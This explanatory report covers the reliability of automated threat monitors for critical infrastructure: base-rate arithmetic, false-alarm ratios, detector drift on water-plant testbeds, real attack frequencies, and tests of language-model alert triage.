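# How reliable are AI monitors that warn of catastrophic threats to critical infrastructure?

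## What do automated threat monitors do, and what counts as a reliable one?

Automated threat monitors read data from sensors, computer networks or cameras and raise an alarm when the data indicate danger. Power grids, waterworks, pipelines, dams and missile defences all use them. Most of these are critical infrastructure, which US policy, as quoted in CADE's *Critical infrastructure*, defines as physical and virtual systems so vital that their loss would badly weaken national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that measure and control the physical equipment in such places, as distinct from the same organisation's office computers. An operator may cut off a town's water needlessly after believing a false alarm, or let contaminated water through after dismissing a true one.

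### One alarm, from sensor to action

Suppose a sensor on a tank in a water treatment plant reports the water level once a second. An industrial computer uses that reading to open and close the tank's inlet valve. The monitor receives the same reading and calculates what the level should be now from the recent behaviour of the level, the valve and the pumps. If the calculated level is 700 mm and the sensor reads 760 mm, the difference of 60 mm is called the residual.

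Whether 60 mm is a lot depends on how far the prediction usually misses. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, put residuals on a common scale with an old statistical formula:

$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_t-\mu_0)^{\top}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(r_t-\mu_0)$$

Here $r_t$ is the list of residuals from all the sensors at time $t$, $\mu_0$ is their average in normal operation, and $\Sigma_0$ describes how much each one normally varies and how they vary together. With a single sensor, the score is half the square of the number of standard deviations between the residual and its average. If the tank's residual averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 mm, then a residual of 60 mm is six standard deviations from the average and scores 18. If the standard deviation were 60 mm, the same residual would score only 0.5.

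The monitor then compares the score with a threshold. Designers often set the threshold at the value that 99% of scores stay below during a period of normal operation. For the imaginary tank, if the residuals follow a bell curve, this rule gives a threshold of about 3.3, so a score of 18 triggers an alarm. *PhaseNet++* (2026) describes a detector with this kind of threshold, tested on recordings from SWaT, a six-stage research water plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Many studies of water-plant monitors use the SWaT recordings, which cover seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers launched 36 attacks.

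The 99% rule also produces false alarms, meaning alarms raised when no threat is present. If normal operation next month resembles last month's, one normal reading in a hundred will cross the threshold, which at one reading a second makes 864 a day. Designers therefore tend to smooth the scores. The detector in *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025), built for water distribution networks, raises an alarm only when the average score over a set period passes the threshold, and clears it only when the score drops back to a lower baseline.

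When the alarm appears on her screen, the operator acknowledges it, which records that she has seen it but has no effect on the water. She has to work out what is wrong (a stuck valve, a leak, a broken sensor, a forged command), how bad it is and where it started. She might send a colleague to look at the tank, close the inlet by hand or call the security team. If she does nothing and the level keeps rising, a separate protective device, called an interlock, may shut the inlet without her. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a simulated chemical plant whose alarms go either to human operators or to AI agents, puts the alarm first, early enough to leave time for correction, then the interlock, and finally a full plant stop.

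### The main kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor checks a measurement against a fixed limit. In *OperAItor*, a high alarm with limit $L$ switches on when the measured value reaches $L$ and switches off only when the value falls below $L-h$. The margin $h$ keeps the alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when the value fluctuates near $L$. Fixed limits are easy to understand and test, but they cannot detect a problem that keeps every reading within its permitted range.

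Hand-written detection rules do a similar job for network traffic and computer logs. A specialist writes down a pattern that attackers tend to leave, such as a burst of failed requests from one address, and the software raises an alert at every match. A lot of harmless activity also matches. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) uses the term "benign triggers" for cases where the rule worked as written but the activity is legitimate on that network.

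Some detectors, like the one monitoring the tank, learn normal behaviour from a record of ordinary operation and flag departures from it. They do not need a description of an attack, so they have some chance of catching one that nobody has seen before. However, they also flag harmless departures. A new pump or a change of season can make what the detector learned out of date, a problem known as drift.

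Image and video monitors scan camera footage of a fence, a dam wall or a pipeline route for shapes they have been trained to associate with intruders, smoke or cracks. They give each frame a score and compare it with a threshold. Missile warning satellites look for the infrared glow of a rocket's exhaust.

Language models are the newest kind of monitor, and they mostly review alerts that other monitors have already raised. Tsegai and colleagues tested this on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on an office network. They gave the alerts to five designs of AI agent, each able to search the logs before deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to a human analyst. Even the best of the five closed 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. When a search found nothing, the agents often took that as evidence that the alert was harmless, although a different search might have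 found signs of the attack. A sixth design, in which one agent argues against each proposed decision and another settles the disagreement, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones, so simply passing on every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. This makes the failures of the five simpler designs look worse. It also makes the sixth design's success weak evidence of how it would perform at a plant where true and false alerts look alike.

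*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners in several other countries, says that predictive models typically work close to a plant's equipment, while language models typically work on the business side, sometimes on data exported from the plant. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

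### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

Each time a monitor examines a case, a threat is either present or absent, and the monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, and threats are far more common in them than at any real plant.

| | Threat present | No threat present |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 40 hits | 120 false alarms |
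| **No alarm** | 10 misses | 11,880 correct silences |

The detection rate is the share of real threats that the monitor flags (here, 40 out of 50, or 80%). Research papers often call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags (120 out of 12,000, or 1%). The predictive value, which papers call precision, is the share of alarms that are true (40 out of 160, or 25%). Weather services report the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that are false (120 out of 160, or 75%).

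The same monitor therefore has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-alarm ratio of 75%. Both figures count the same 120 false alarms. The rate divides them by all harmless cases, nearly all of which raised no alarm, while the ratio divides them by all alarms. A vendor who quotes the 1% is describing how the monitor handles harmless cases, but an operator who has just received an alarm needs to know that 75% of alarms are false.

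ForecastWatch's glossary entry *False Alarm Rate* says weather forecasters commonly confuse the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, with the false alarm rate, the share of non-events that trigger a warning. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues, 2007) reported a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three in four warnings were false. That figure is a false alarm ratio, and it doesn't measure how often forecasters issued warnings on days without tornadoes. The same researchers corrected the name in a *Corrigendum* (2009). They had also checked 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used either term, and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions. The same confusion can mislead people about a plant monitor, because its false-positive rate alone doesn't show how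 many of its alarms are correct.

Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is an even worse guide. Threats are so rare that the monitor in the table is right 98.9% of the time, while one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.6% of the time. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports 96% accuracy for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 language model, in sorting 100 security alerts, half of them real. The model flagged all 50 real alerts and 4 of the 50 harmless ones, so 93% of the alerts it flagged were real. With the same error rates and the mix of cases in the table, only about 5% of flagged alerts would be real.

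A monitor's measured reliability also depends on what counts as a case. Shi and colleagues score each timestamp separately. If an attack lasts twenty minutes and the monitor flags one minute of it, the detection rate by timestamp is 5%, although an operator who saw that minute would say the monitor caught the attack. The results also depend on what counts as a threat. An alarm that an engineer traces to a failing valve is false if the monitor is meant to find attackers, but true if it is meant to find faults. Engineers distinguish false alarms from nuisance alarms, which are technically correct but need no action from the person who receives them, such as a low-pressure alarm on a pump that the crew has switched off for repair.

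### Three questions inside the word "reliable"

People who call a monitor reliable may mean that it detects threats. The detection rate measures this, but it means little without the number of false alarms, since a monitor that sounded constantly would detect every threat. Both depend on the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports a compact neural network for water plants that gives each stretch of data a probability of being abnormal. With the threshold at 0.3, the network caught 99.88% of the abnormal stretches in validation. Higher thresholds gave fewer false alarms but more misses. The paper advises against a very high threshold, on the grounds that an undetected fault in a water system does more harm than an extra alert. That is reasonable for any single alert, but harder to defend as the same few people receive more of them.

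Others may call a monitor reliable if its alarms are usually true. The share of alarms that are true is called the predictive value, and it depends on the plant as much as on the monitor. It falls as threats become rarer, even if the detector has not changed. In their guidance, CISA and ASD advise operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate, which is how often real threats occur among the cases the monitor examines. A vendor cannot advertise a single predictive value because it would differ between customers.

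The last meaning of "reliable" concerns how people respond to the monitor. An operator can ignore a true alarm, which is a failure of compliance (acting when the monitor raises an alarm), or trust a silent monitor while something breaks, which is a failure of reliance (taking no action while it is quiet). CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of both in their guidance, because alarm errors distract and tire operators, and heavy dependence on AI makes them likely to miss whatever the AI misses.

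Testing the detector alone won't reveal these human errors, but they matter as much as the detector's own. If operators dismissed half of the 40 true alarms in the table, the plant would respond to 20 of the 50 threats, so a detection rate of 80% would become a response rate of 40%. A language model that screens alarms before they reach operators can also dismiss true ones. If it wrongly closed 40% of them, the share of threats that reached an operator would fall from 80% to 48%.

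### How widely plants use AI monitors

The figures for 2026 come mostly from surveys and vendors. A Cisco survey of more than 1,000 industrial decision-makers in 19 countries, covered by RCR Wireless (2026), found that 61% of organisations run AI in live operations and that 20% regard their deployments as mature. These percentages cover all industrial AI, not only threat monitoring.

A narrower survey by Takepoint Research, announced in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), asked about OT security. Of its respondents, 33.8% reported using AI for threat detection and alerting, 31.5% for network monitoring and anomaly detection, and 22.2% for incident response and triage. Only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions, and 5.0% had AI agents in production. The higher percentages probably include trials, since they are otherwise hard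 to reconcile with the 7.9%. Security vendors sponsored the survey and their announcement gives no sample size, so these numbers indicate only a rough order of magnitude. Just 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations, which may be more informative than the adoption figures.

Many plants have little network monitoring of any kind. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that 46% of the OT environments the company assessed had adequate monitoring, but Dragos sells such monitoring and its clients are not a random sample. In the United States, a federal rule will increase monitoring in the electricity sector. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved the rule in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). It requires operators of the more important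 grid control systems to monitor, detect and evaluate anomalous activity inside their protected networks. The rule becomes enforceable in October 2028 and does not require AI.

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Britain also has limited information on where and how operators use AI, how dependent on it they are becoming, and whether they have safeguards for when it fails. Evidence is scattered across sectors, and no method of assessing AI's effect on resilience is widely used. The project team is developing one from interviews, surveys and workshops, with the most detailed evidence coming from energy and water. The framework will track how exposed a sector is to AI, where the resulting fragility comes from, and how mature the measures against it are.

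## Why are most alarms about rare disasters false?

The imaginary monitor in the table above had a predictive value of 25%, so one alarm in four was true. Threats made up 50 of its 12,050 cases. Suppose the monitor keeps its detection rate of 80% and false-positive rate of 1%, but examines a hundred times as many harmless cases while the number of threats stays at 50. It still flags 40 of the threats, but it also flags 1% of the 1,200,000 harmless cases. That adds 12,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 301 is true.

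### Bayes' rule in counts and in odds

Bayes' rule turns this count into a formula. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{predictive value}=\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are true alarms, and the denominator is the share that are alarms, true or false. When threats are very rare, $b\,d$ is tiny and $1-b$ is almost 1, so false alarms make up nearly all of the denominator.

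The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of threats with the number of harmless cases:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Statisticians call the first fraction on the right the prior odds and the second the likelihood ratio. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 24,000 and the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 300 that an alarm is true. The alarm is strong evidence, since it raises the odds of a threat eightyfold, but the prior odds are so low that a threat remains unlikely.

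The odds form also shows that reducing false positives can help far more than detecting more threats. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would multiply the odds that an alarm is true by only 1.25, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would multiply them by ten. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

### Axelsson's argument

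*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for intruders. Its introductory example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge the evidence without considering how rare the condition is.

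He then imagined a small office network with a few dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Intruders make two attempts a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be true. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be true. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed intrusions do.

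The network was hypothetical, and Axelsson said future work should measure the frequencies he had assumed. A longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared his requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to the target. He doubted the problem would ease with time, because faster computers write more records and he didn't expect intrusions to increase as quickly.

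### Ten years at one plant

A water plant or substation can expect far fewer than two attempted intrusions a day. A detector that judges the state of a plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises about three false alarms a day, or about 1,050 a year. If the plant suffers one real attack in ten years and the detector catches it, the staff will receive roughly 10,500 false alarms and one true alarm in that time.

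Many detectors have a higher false-positive rate than that. Researchers at Ulster University and IQRA National University built an AI intrusion detector for renewable-energy grids with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, according to pv magazine, which calls the rate "very low". At 2,880 decisions a day, the detector would produce 72 false alarms daily. In the researchers' test, 95.4% of its alarms were true, which was possible only because attacks made up a large share of the test data.

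The figure of 10,500 false alarms counts every 30-second decision separately, but alarms tend to come in clusters. If a valve sticks for ten minutes, the detector may raise 20 alarms in a row, which the operator will treat as one problem. If all the false alarms came in runs of 20, the plant would have about 525 false episodes in ten years, or one a week. A single hour-long attack would also produce a cluster. It would span 120 decisions, and a detector that flags 80% of them would raise 96 true alarms. About 0.9% of the ten years' alarms would then be true, but only one of the 526 episodes, or 0.2%, would be an attack. The episode count is closer to the operator's workload, since she investigates problems rather than individual readings.

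Axelsson handled clusters by treating ten log records as one event, though he acknowledged that different detectors and different intrusions call for different units.

Clusters of false alarms also make it less useful for an operator to wait for an alarm to repeat. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row at any given moment would be one in a billion, and the chance of such a run at the plant within ten years would be only about 1%. But if a stuck valve causes 20 false alarms in a row, requiring three consecutive alarms won't filter them out.

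### How often do real attacks happen?

The assumed rate of one attack in ten years is probably too high for most plants. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 publicly reported cyberattacks worldwide that had physical effects on industry, transport or infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter works for a company that sells OT security equipment, but the report gives references for each case, so readers can check the list.

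Only seven of the 57 attacks hit oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining. In three, the attackers are known to have tampered with the controls. One attack released an extra 497 litres of water a second from a Norwegian dam for four hours, into a river that can carry 20,000. Another stopped the turbine at a small Polish hydroelectric plant, and the third changed the water pressure at a Canadian utility. The other four were ransomware attacks or had no published explanation, and a monitor on pumps and tanks might have had nothing to detect.

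Peterson (2026) points out in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* that percentages can mislead when numbers are this small. Ginter and colleagues correctly write that attacks by nation states and hacktivists doubled in 2025, but the rise was from 7 to 14. Attacks by nation states alone fell from 6 to 3.

The list is also incomplete. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-incident team, describes an attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. The attackers disabled controllers and cut communication with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity. Ginter and colleagues classed the attack as a near miss and did not count it. In August 2026, eight months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack from the same month,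 on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents. That attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's process-water treatment system, but operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. Including it would raise the count of infrastructure attacks in 2025 from seven to eight.

Some cases are hard to classify even after they become public. ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* reports that a small British power plant shut down for four days after a cyberattack that came to light in August 2026. The government has not said whether the attackers reached the control systems or whether staff disconnected the plant as a precaution.

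Ginter and colleagues doubt that many serious attacks stay hidden. They cite a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which about ten of 330 respondents reported that a security incident had degraded or stopped an engineering system in the previous year. They call this a small number, but a rate of 3% a year across all the world's industrial sites would produce far more than 57 cases. The survey included staff mistakes and minor disruptions, so the rate of serious attacks is probably well below 3%.

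Attacks on American water systems in 2026 allow a rough estimate of how often real attacks occur in one sector in a bad year. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported in July that a coordinated attack had led some utilities to issue boil-water notices and switch to manual operation. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* puts the number of states affected at a dozen or more, with over 30 systems hit in Minnesota alone, and notes that no federal rule requires local utilities to report such attacks. According to Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, the Environmental Protection Agency counts about 50,000 community water systems. If attackers physically disrupted 100 of them in 2026, a guess that allows for unreported cases, the rate was one attack per system every 500 years.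 The rate in an ordinary year may be lower, since the 2025 list contains no American water system.

The table below applies both rates to the detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate, assuming it catches every attack and that each attack counts as one true alarm.

| Current rate of attacks at one plant | False alarms per true alarm now | If attacks become 10 times more common | If attacks become 100 times more common |
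|---|---|---|---|
| One in 500 years | 526,000 | 52,600 | 5,260 |
| One in 10 years | 10,500 | 1,050 | 105 |

Even at ten attacks a year, the most extreme case in the table, about 99% of alarms would be false. With the false-positive rate that Axelsson wanted, 1 in 100,000, false alarms would be a hundred times rarer, and at ten attacks a year there would be about one for each true alarm.

Even if attacks on a plant became a hundred times more frequent than one in 500 years, the plant would still have thousands of false alarms for each true one. A large increase is conceivable. Ginter and colleagues warn that automated AI attacks could cause a jump like the one that ransomware brought between 2019 and 2021. A security executive told ITPro that the group behind the attacks on American water utilities was already using AI-generated scripts to search the internet for exposed controllers.

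Attacks also come in waves, which a long-run average doesn't show. Suppose a state learns that attackers are working through its water systems and will probably reach one in 30 this week. The detector will raise about 20 false alarms at each plant that week, or about 600 for each true one. The long-run figure for the same detector is 526,000, nearly 900 times higher. An operator who knows about the campaign therefore has good reason to take an alarm more seriously than she did a month earlier.

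### When is a probably false alarm worth acting on?

An alarm can be almost certainly false and still be worth a response. Let $p$ be the probability that the threat is real, given the alarm. Let $C$ be the cost of acting, and $L$ the loss that acting would avert if the threat were real. Acting costs $C$ either way, while doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. On average, then, acting is cheaper when

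$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a successful attack on the plant would cause $10 million of damage, and sending someone to read the gauge on the tank costs $20 of staff time. If the check would allow staff to stop the attack, it is worth making whenever the chance of a real threat is above 1 in 500,000. If an attack happens once in ten years, about 1 in 10,500 alarms is real, so each check prevents about $950 of damage on average.

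By contrast, if shutting down the plant costs $100,000, it makes sense only when the chance of a real threat is above 1 in 100. The chance given an alarm alone is far lower. Shutting down for all 1,050 alarms a year would cost $105 million, to prevent attacks that cost an average of $1 million a year.

A low-cost check can also provide the evidence needed to justify an expensive response, such as a shutdown. Suppose the gauge on the tank doesn't match the reading on the screen, and such a mismatch is 500 times more likely in an attack than in a false alarm. The odds of an attack then rise from 1:10,500 to about 1:21, a probability of 4.5%, which is high enough to justify the cost of the shutdown. This works only if the attackers can't also alter the gauge.

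Waiting is another way to gather evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a mathematical model for choosing how long to wait after an alarm before acting. The best policy proved hard to put into practice, but in simulations a simpler one did better than several common rules, such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. However, damage can continue during the wait, and $L$ includes only the damage that a response can still prevent. Hammer recounts that a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes in January 2024 after attackers guessed a password. A check within ten minutes could have prevented most of the spill, but a check an hour later would have been too late to prevent any.

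The rule depends on the base rate of attacks, which nobody knows well. At one attack in 500 years, a check would save only $19 on average, slightly less than the $20 it costs. The $20 also leaves out the other work an operator can't do while she checks alarms, which matters more as the number of alarms grows. If each check takes ten minutes, the three or so false alarms a day from one detector take only half an hour. Fifty such detectors would raise 144 false alarms a day, which would take 24 hours to check. An operator who spends her whole shift on them has no time for anything else, including a true alarm.

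Some responses to an alarm are themselves dangerous. The July 2026 attack in Clayton County, Georgia, lowered the water pressure and forced the water authority to issue a boil-water advisory, according to CBS News. An operator who cut off the supply after a false alarm could cause the same harm. Ginter and colleagues say engineers are unwilling to install systems that automatically block suspected intrusions, because the software might mistake legitimate activity for an attack and disable something that keeps the plant safe.

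Missile warning is the extreme case. A nuclear strike launched in response to an alarm would kill enormous numbers of people and could avert only part of the loss from an attack already under way. $C$ may therefore equal or exceed $L$, and if it does, even an alarm known to be true would not justify the strike under this rule.

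## Which harmless events set off the alarms?

A monitor's false-positive rate depends on what the plant is doing, although the calculations above treated it as fixed. A worn pump or a scheduled software job can produce the same evidence as an attack. On one set of water-plant recordings, a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal moments flagged about 80% of them.

### How a harmless change becomes an alarm

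The detector on the imaginary water tank has a threshold of 3.3. Its residuals had a standard deviation of 10 mm in past data, so it raises an alarm when the sensor reads more than about 26 mm above or below the predicted level.

Suppose the pump that empties the tank wears down and moves a little less water. The detector still predicts the level that a new pump would produce, so the true level is on average 30 mm above the prediction. The tank is in no danger, but a residual of 30 mm scores 4.5. Individual readings scatter around the new average, and about two thirds of them cross the threshold. At one reading a second, false alarms rise from 864 a day to about 57,000.

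Harmless changes set off a detector more easily if its predictions closely matched past data. If the tank's residuals had a standard deviation of 2 mm, the same worn pump would produce a score of 112.5. Real plants have dozens of sensors, and a small change in a reading that normally hardly varies can dominate the combined score.

Shi and colleagues tested five published detectors on the SWaT recordings. They set each threshold by the 99% rule, using attack-free training data, then counted how many normal moments in the later recording crossed it. Four of the detectors flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of normal moments, while the fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3%.

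The four detectors also flagged about 94% of the moments under attack. Dividing that by the 80% of harmless moments they flagged gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so an alarm from one of them hardly changed the odds of an attack. GeCo flagged only 69% of attack moments, but its likelihood ratio was about 53.

All five detectors examined the same plant, so their results must differ partly because of what each had learned. The four that failed are neural networks, while GeCo derives a model of the physical process from normal operation. One network's typical score in normal operation rose to about 10,000 times its expected value, roughly as if every sensor had moved 100 standard deviations from its average. The scores don't show what had changed in the plant, and Shi and colleagues did not identify a physical cause.

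### Drift, and the risk in correcting it

Drift can also build up over years. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on SWaT data from 2015 and set to raise about one false alarm every three hours. The detector responds to sudden rises in its score, which should make it less sensitive to slow changes. But on attack-free data from the same plant in 2017, it raised three or four alarms an hour, repeatedly attributing them to one sensor and a few others. The paper cites earlier work saying that industrial users may consider even one false alarm in six months excessive. At three an hour, the detector would raise about 13,000 in that time.

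Koistinen and colleagues list worn equipment, ageing sensors and changes in the environment among the ordinary causes of drift. They didn't examine the signals closely enough to say which was responsible, but repeated alarms from the same few sensors convinced them that something had shifted.

Recalculating the average residual from recent data can stop the false alarms, but it can also hide an attack. In the imaginary tank, once the new average is 30 mm, a residual of 30 mm scores zero and the false alarms stop. An attacker who held the level 30 mm too high for long enough would get the same result, because the attack would shift the average too.

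Shi and colleagues tested this on SWaT, which includes a ten-hour stretch of attack. Every hour, they recalculated the average residuals and their usual variation from a 12-hour window that ended one hour earlier. By the end of the long attack, about three quarters of that window was attack data. They also tried a guarded version, which skips an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's scores were unusually high.

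The comparison uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUC can still flag 80% of normal moments if its threshold is set too low.

| Detector on SWaT | AUC, never updated | AUC, updated every hour | AUC, guarded updates |
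|---|---|---|---|
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

Hourly updating made every detector worse at separating attacks from normal operation. With the guard, FuSAGNet performed better than it had without updates, but the guard didn't help GeCo, which had hardly drifted and had little to gain from an update. On recordings from WADI, a water distribution testbed, however, three of the five detectors had drifted badly, and guarded updates raised their AUC by 0.20 to 0.34.

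It therefore makes sense to update only the detectors that have drifted. Shi and colleagues checked for drift without needing to know when attacks occurred. They took the median of the hourly median scores and compared it with the score expected in normal operation. They updated the detector if this median was more than ten times the expected score and left it alone if it was less than three times, and no case fell in between.

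Across fifteen combinations of detector and dataset, the mean AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with guarded updates for all combinations, and 0.809 with guarded updates only for those the test selected. The eight combinations it did not select would all have performed worse if updated. Of the seven it selected, four improved and three, all on SWaT, fell by up to 0.037.

The gain is probably smaller in practice. The test used each whole recording, whereas an operator has to decide without knowing what comes next. A long attack also raises the median score, so it could trigger a recommendation to update, and the update would then hide the attack. When the researchers tried the rule on short runs of a distillation plant, results improved on only 5 of the 17 recordings it marked for updating and got worse on 8.

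A less drastic option is to adjust only the alarm threshold and keep the detector's existing model of normal behavior. For NSIBF, setting the threshold from the scores of the preceding hours cut the share of normal moments flagged from 80.3% to 3.3%, and the detector still caught 71.1% of attack moments. With the same adjustment, GDN flagged 10.4% of normal moments and caught only 16.4% of attack moments.

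Koistinen and colleagues had a similar problem when they reset their 2015 detector's threshold with the 2017 data. False alarms returned to the intended rate, but the detector then failed to detect attacks reliably in recordings from 2019. A low false alarm rate after an adjustment is therefore no evidence that a monitor still detects attacks.

### Maintenance, mode changes, sensors and radio links

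Some changes are deliberate. A technician who recalibrates a sensor shifts all its later readings, and an engineer who rearranges equipment may change how readings relate to each other. Resetting a detector's threshold can compensate for shifted readings, but the detector still won't have learned the new relationships. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that somebody changed the SWaT plant's configuration between 2015 and 2019, which would explain why their adjusted detector failed.

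Other alarms come when equipment switches operating modes. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, built a detector that works out the formula an industrial controller uses to turn sensor readings into commands, and raises an alarm when the commands stop following it. Many controllers have several modes, each with its own formula. One of the test systems, a simulated frequency controller for a power grid, drops part of its calculation when the error is large and restores it when the error shrinks.

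During a mode switch, the commands can fluctuate and the anomaly score spikes. Zhou and colleagues smooth the scores to keep these spikes from counting as attacks. Suppose each smoothed score is 20% of the new score plus 80% of the previous smoothed one. Starting from zero, a single score of 10 raises the smoothed score to only 2, below the tank's threshold of 3.3, but a second score of 10 raises it to 3.6 and triggers the alarm. An attack that lasts for one reading would also go undetected. Starting up or shutting down a plant involves many mode switches, often over minutes or hours, so light smoothing probably won't be enough to prevent false alarms.

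A faulty reading during operation directly produces a large residual. Faulty readings in the training data do more lasting harm because they distort what the detector learns. Zhou and colleagues list interference, vibration and noise in data collection as sources of such readings, and they tested the effect by adding outliers to SWaT data. Their method had to recover a formula that was a weighted sum of the last three readings, with weights of 0.8 and 0.16 on the latest two. It estimated those weights as 0.80 and 0.17 with clean data, but as 0.99 and −0.23 with outliers and no protection against them. A detector built on the wrong formula could treat ordinary changes in the readings as deviations. Discarding the readings that fitted worst brought the estimates back to 0.80 and 0.16.

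A disturbed wireless link can also make the timing of messages on an industrial network less regular. Some detectors monitor this timing because an attacker who inserts or delays messages changes it. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, simulated an industrial system with wired and wireless links and left the physical process unchanged. On one link, messages sent over a wire arrived an average of 46.06 milliseconds apart, with a standard deviation of 0.37 milliseconds. Over a disturbed wireless channel, the average was almost the same, at 45.97 milliseconds, but the standard deviation was 1.47. On another link, with a message every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation rose from 0.02 to 0.67.

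A simple detector might flag any gap outside the range that held 99% of the gaps on the wire. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a disturbed wireless channel would put about half of the first link's gaps and more than 90% of the second's outside that range. Even a wireless channel in perfect condition would put roughly two thirds of the second link's gaps outside it, because those gaps had varied so little on the wire. Lenz and colleagues warn that timing-based detectors can't distinguish a disturbed channel from an attack, but they don't report the number of false alerts.

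They also tried a language model as a detector on SWaT, hoping to avoid setting thresholds and other parameters by hand. Monitoring the whole plant at once needed more than the 96 GB of memory on their graphics card, so they gave the model one stage at a time. Like the other detectors, it reacted to ordinary variation, and it raised alerts so constantly that the attacks were impossible to pick out, except in the fifth stage, where readings vary comparatively little. The model's reasoning was also opaque, so an operator would have had trouble sorting true alerts from false ones. This was an exploratory trial on a single dataset, so it is weak evidence of what newer or specially trained models could do.

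### Legitimate activity on computer networks

Computer network monitors also raise many alerts that are correct but unneeded. For example, a rule may look for an outdated version of Java and find one that the organisation keeps because an old system depends on it. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's security alerts. The practitioners reported very high rates of false positives but attributed most of them to benign triggers like the Java match, which are classed here as nuisance alarms.

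Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, quantify the problem using 115 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The alerts date from 2018 to 2022, so the volumes are out of date, but few organisations have released comparable data. The centre's network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine, although from 2020 an automatic system handled some of them.

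Only 0.01% of the alerts belonged to attacks that succeeded. At least 27% came from attempts that failed, and 49% were benign triggers. About three quarters of the alerts were therefore correct in the narrow sense that the activity matched a rule, and a detector that matched its rules more accurately would still have raised them. Removing them requires knowing what is normal and permitted on that particular network. Analysts often respond by writing permanent exclusions into the rules, a habit that *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines.

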